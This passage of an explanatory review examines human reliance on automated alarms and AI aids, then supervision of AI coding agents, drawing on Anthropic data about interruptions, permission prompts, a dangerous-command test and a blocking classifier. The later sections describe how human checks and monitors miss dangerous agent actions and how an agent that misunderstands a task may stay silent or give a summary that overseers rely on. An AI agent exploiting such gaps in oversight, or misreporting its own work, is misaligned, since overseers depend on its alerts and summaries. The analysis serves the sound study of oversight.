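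The experiment's results do not show separately how often students followed "Danger" and "Safe" messages, so they cannot be used to distinguish compliance from reliance. In interviews, students with the least reliable system said they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully and found the automatic hiding of images unacceptable, while those with the most reliable system were comfortable with it. This fits the laboratory finding that the more an aid misses, the more people check while it is silent. However, the interviews did not measure how often the students checked, and none of the students worked as screeners.

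### Less effort, but not more agreement

AI systems often give a probability instead of sounding an alarm. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to classify statements as true or false. An AI gave its estimate, *x*, of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, which means that 90 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 0.9 were true.

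Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever was larger. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than that. They put in less effort on these statements but still gave their own judgement too much weight. They relied on the AI too much in deciding how hard to look and too little in deciding what to answer, so neither trust nor distrust alone describes their behaviour.

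Agarwal and colleagues then examined whether participants gave the AI too little weight because they underestimated its accuracy or because they overestimated their own. Almost all of the effect came from overconfidence in their own information. Students in the blurred-digit task had also given too much weight to what they saw themselves. If overconfidence is the cause, telling people how accurate the AI is may not help much, and showing them how often they themselves are wrong might help more.

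The drop in effort only slightly affected the quality of people's own judgements. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases, along with its estimate. But showing them the estimate added almost nothing, because it carried little information in those cases. Where people had to make every decision, a signal with three levels worked about as well as an exact probability. This is more encouraging for likelihood alarms than Zhou's result with four messages.

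The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, the best policy would still pass some cases to people but would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. As aids improve, a person who checks their answers adds less accuracy on average. The fact-checking task did not test reliance in the narrow sense, because the AI gave an estimate for every statement and so was never silent.

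### An assistant that decides what to leave out

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) studied 114 people as they monitored four simulated drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers and clicked on any value that became critical. A voice assistant could not announce every problem in time, so participants had to find some themselves. Before each scene, a briefing covered either most or only a few of the problems to come.

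One assistant described each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. After that, it could give only a generic tone. The other assistant took account of the briefing. It used shorter messages when the listener could work out the rest, such as "battery low" without the drone's number, and saved speaking time for problems the listener did not expect.

| | Full descriptions | Adapted to the listener |
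|---|---|---|
| All problems caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught when the briefing covered few | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Late problems announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |

When the first assistant had run out of time, people caught fewer than half of the late problems. This resembles the drone pilots' trouble with unannounced failures in busy periods. It does not prove that people were relying on the assistant, because no group worked without one, and the late problems may have been hard to catch anyway.

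With an ordinary alarm, silence suggests that nothing is wrong, but with the assistant that adapted to its listener, or with Herdt and colleagues' quiet alarms, it could also mean that the system is treating the problem as one the operator already knows about. An operator who has forgotten the briefing, or looked at a reading without noticing it, may then wrongly assume that nothing is wrong. The adapted messages worked well in Das and colleagues' experiment, but the briefing came just before each scene, so people had little time to forget it.

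### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, while a person supervises. The person can wait for the agent to ask for help or step in unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is unusual in counting both the agent's questions and the user's interruptions. It uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A "turn" in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

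New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

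That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of unprompted checks. If a user checks the agent's work, finds nothing wrong and lets it continue, the check leaves no record. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action before it happens. So the rise in interruptions could come partly from the change in settings, or from experienced users giving the agent harder tasks. The data show that some people who let the agent work without approval still watch it.

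The reasons for stopping also differ from those behind an alarm. Claude sorted 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into categories, of which these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | | Why the user interrupted | |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
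| To clarify a request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent mostly stopped to ask for a decision or information, and rarely to warn that something had gone wrong. Only about a third of users' interruptions clearly corrected the agent or gave it missing information. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can detect some of its own uncertainty, but doesn't show that it stops at the right moments.

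### Approving almost everything

Permission prompts are closer to alarms. The agent pauses before an action and shows the user the proposed command, so the raw data come with the alert. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

People who read every prompt could still approve 97 per cent of them, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To find out whether people do read them, the company had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals. During a programming session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

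This looks like the cry-wolf effect, even though checking meant only reading a line of text. In the chemical plant experiments, most people checked alarms that were nearly always false as long as checking was easy and they had little else to do. But the testers had a job to finish, and nothing in their work suggested that a prompt might matter. They also knew they were in a test environment and not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

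Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic classifier that reviews commands without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, testers had refused six, or about 5 per cent. Together they would have caught 943, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. They are weak evidence of how well people would do if they saw only a few prompts, each likely to matter.

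The classifier also changes the user's job. When every action required a prompt, the main danger was careless approval, a failure of compliance. Now that prompts are few, users have to decide when to check the work unprompted, which the test did not measure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

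A drone's alert is separate from the engine it monitors, so a failing engine does not usually damage the alert. An agent that asks for help is both the alarm and the process being monitored. If it misunderstands a task, it may take the wrong action and also see no reason to ask. Its silence is then least reliable when the user most needs a warning. A separate classifier avoids part of this problem but can make its own errors.

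An agent's request also doesn't necessarily mean that something has failed. The agent may need a password or a choice between two good designs, so there may be no true or false alarm to count, and the PPV has no clear meaning. The NPV is just as hard to estimate, because a mistake in a program can go unnoticed for months and nobody knows how many turns without a request were free of errors.

A pilot can ignore an alert and keep flying, but an agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no more work on that task until it gets an answer. A high response rate to its questions may therefore show only that users want the work to continue. When users check an agent that has not asked for help, they often begin with its own summary of what it has done, so they are relying on the system they are trying to check. An independent check would mean reading the changed files, running tests that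 the agent did not write, or looking at what the program does.
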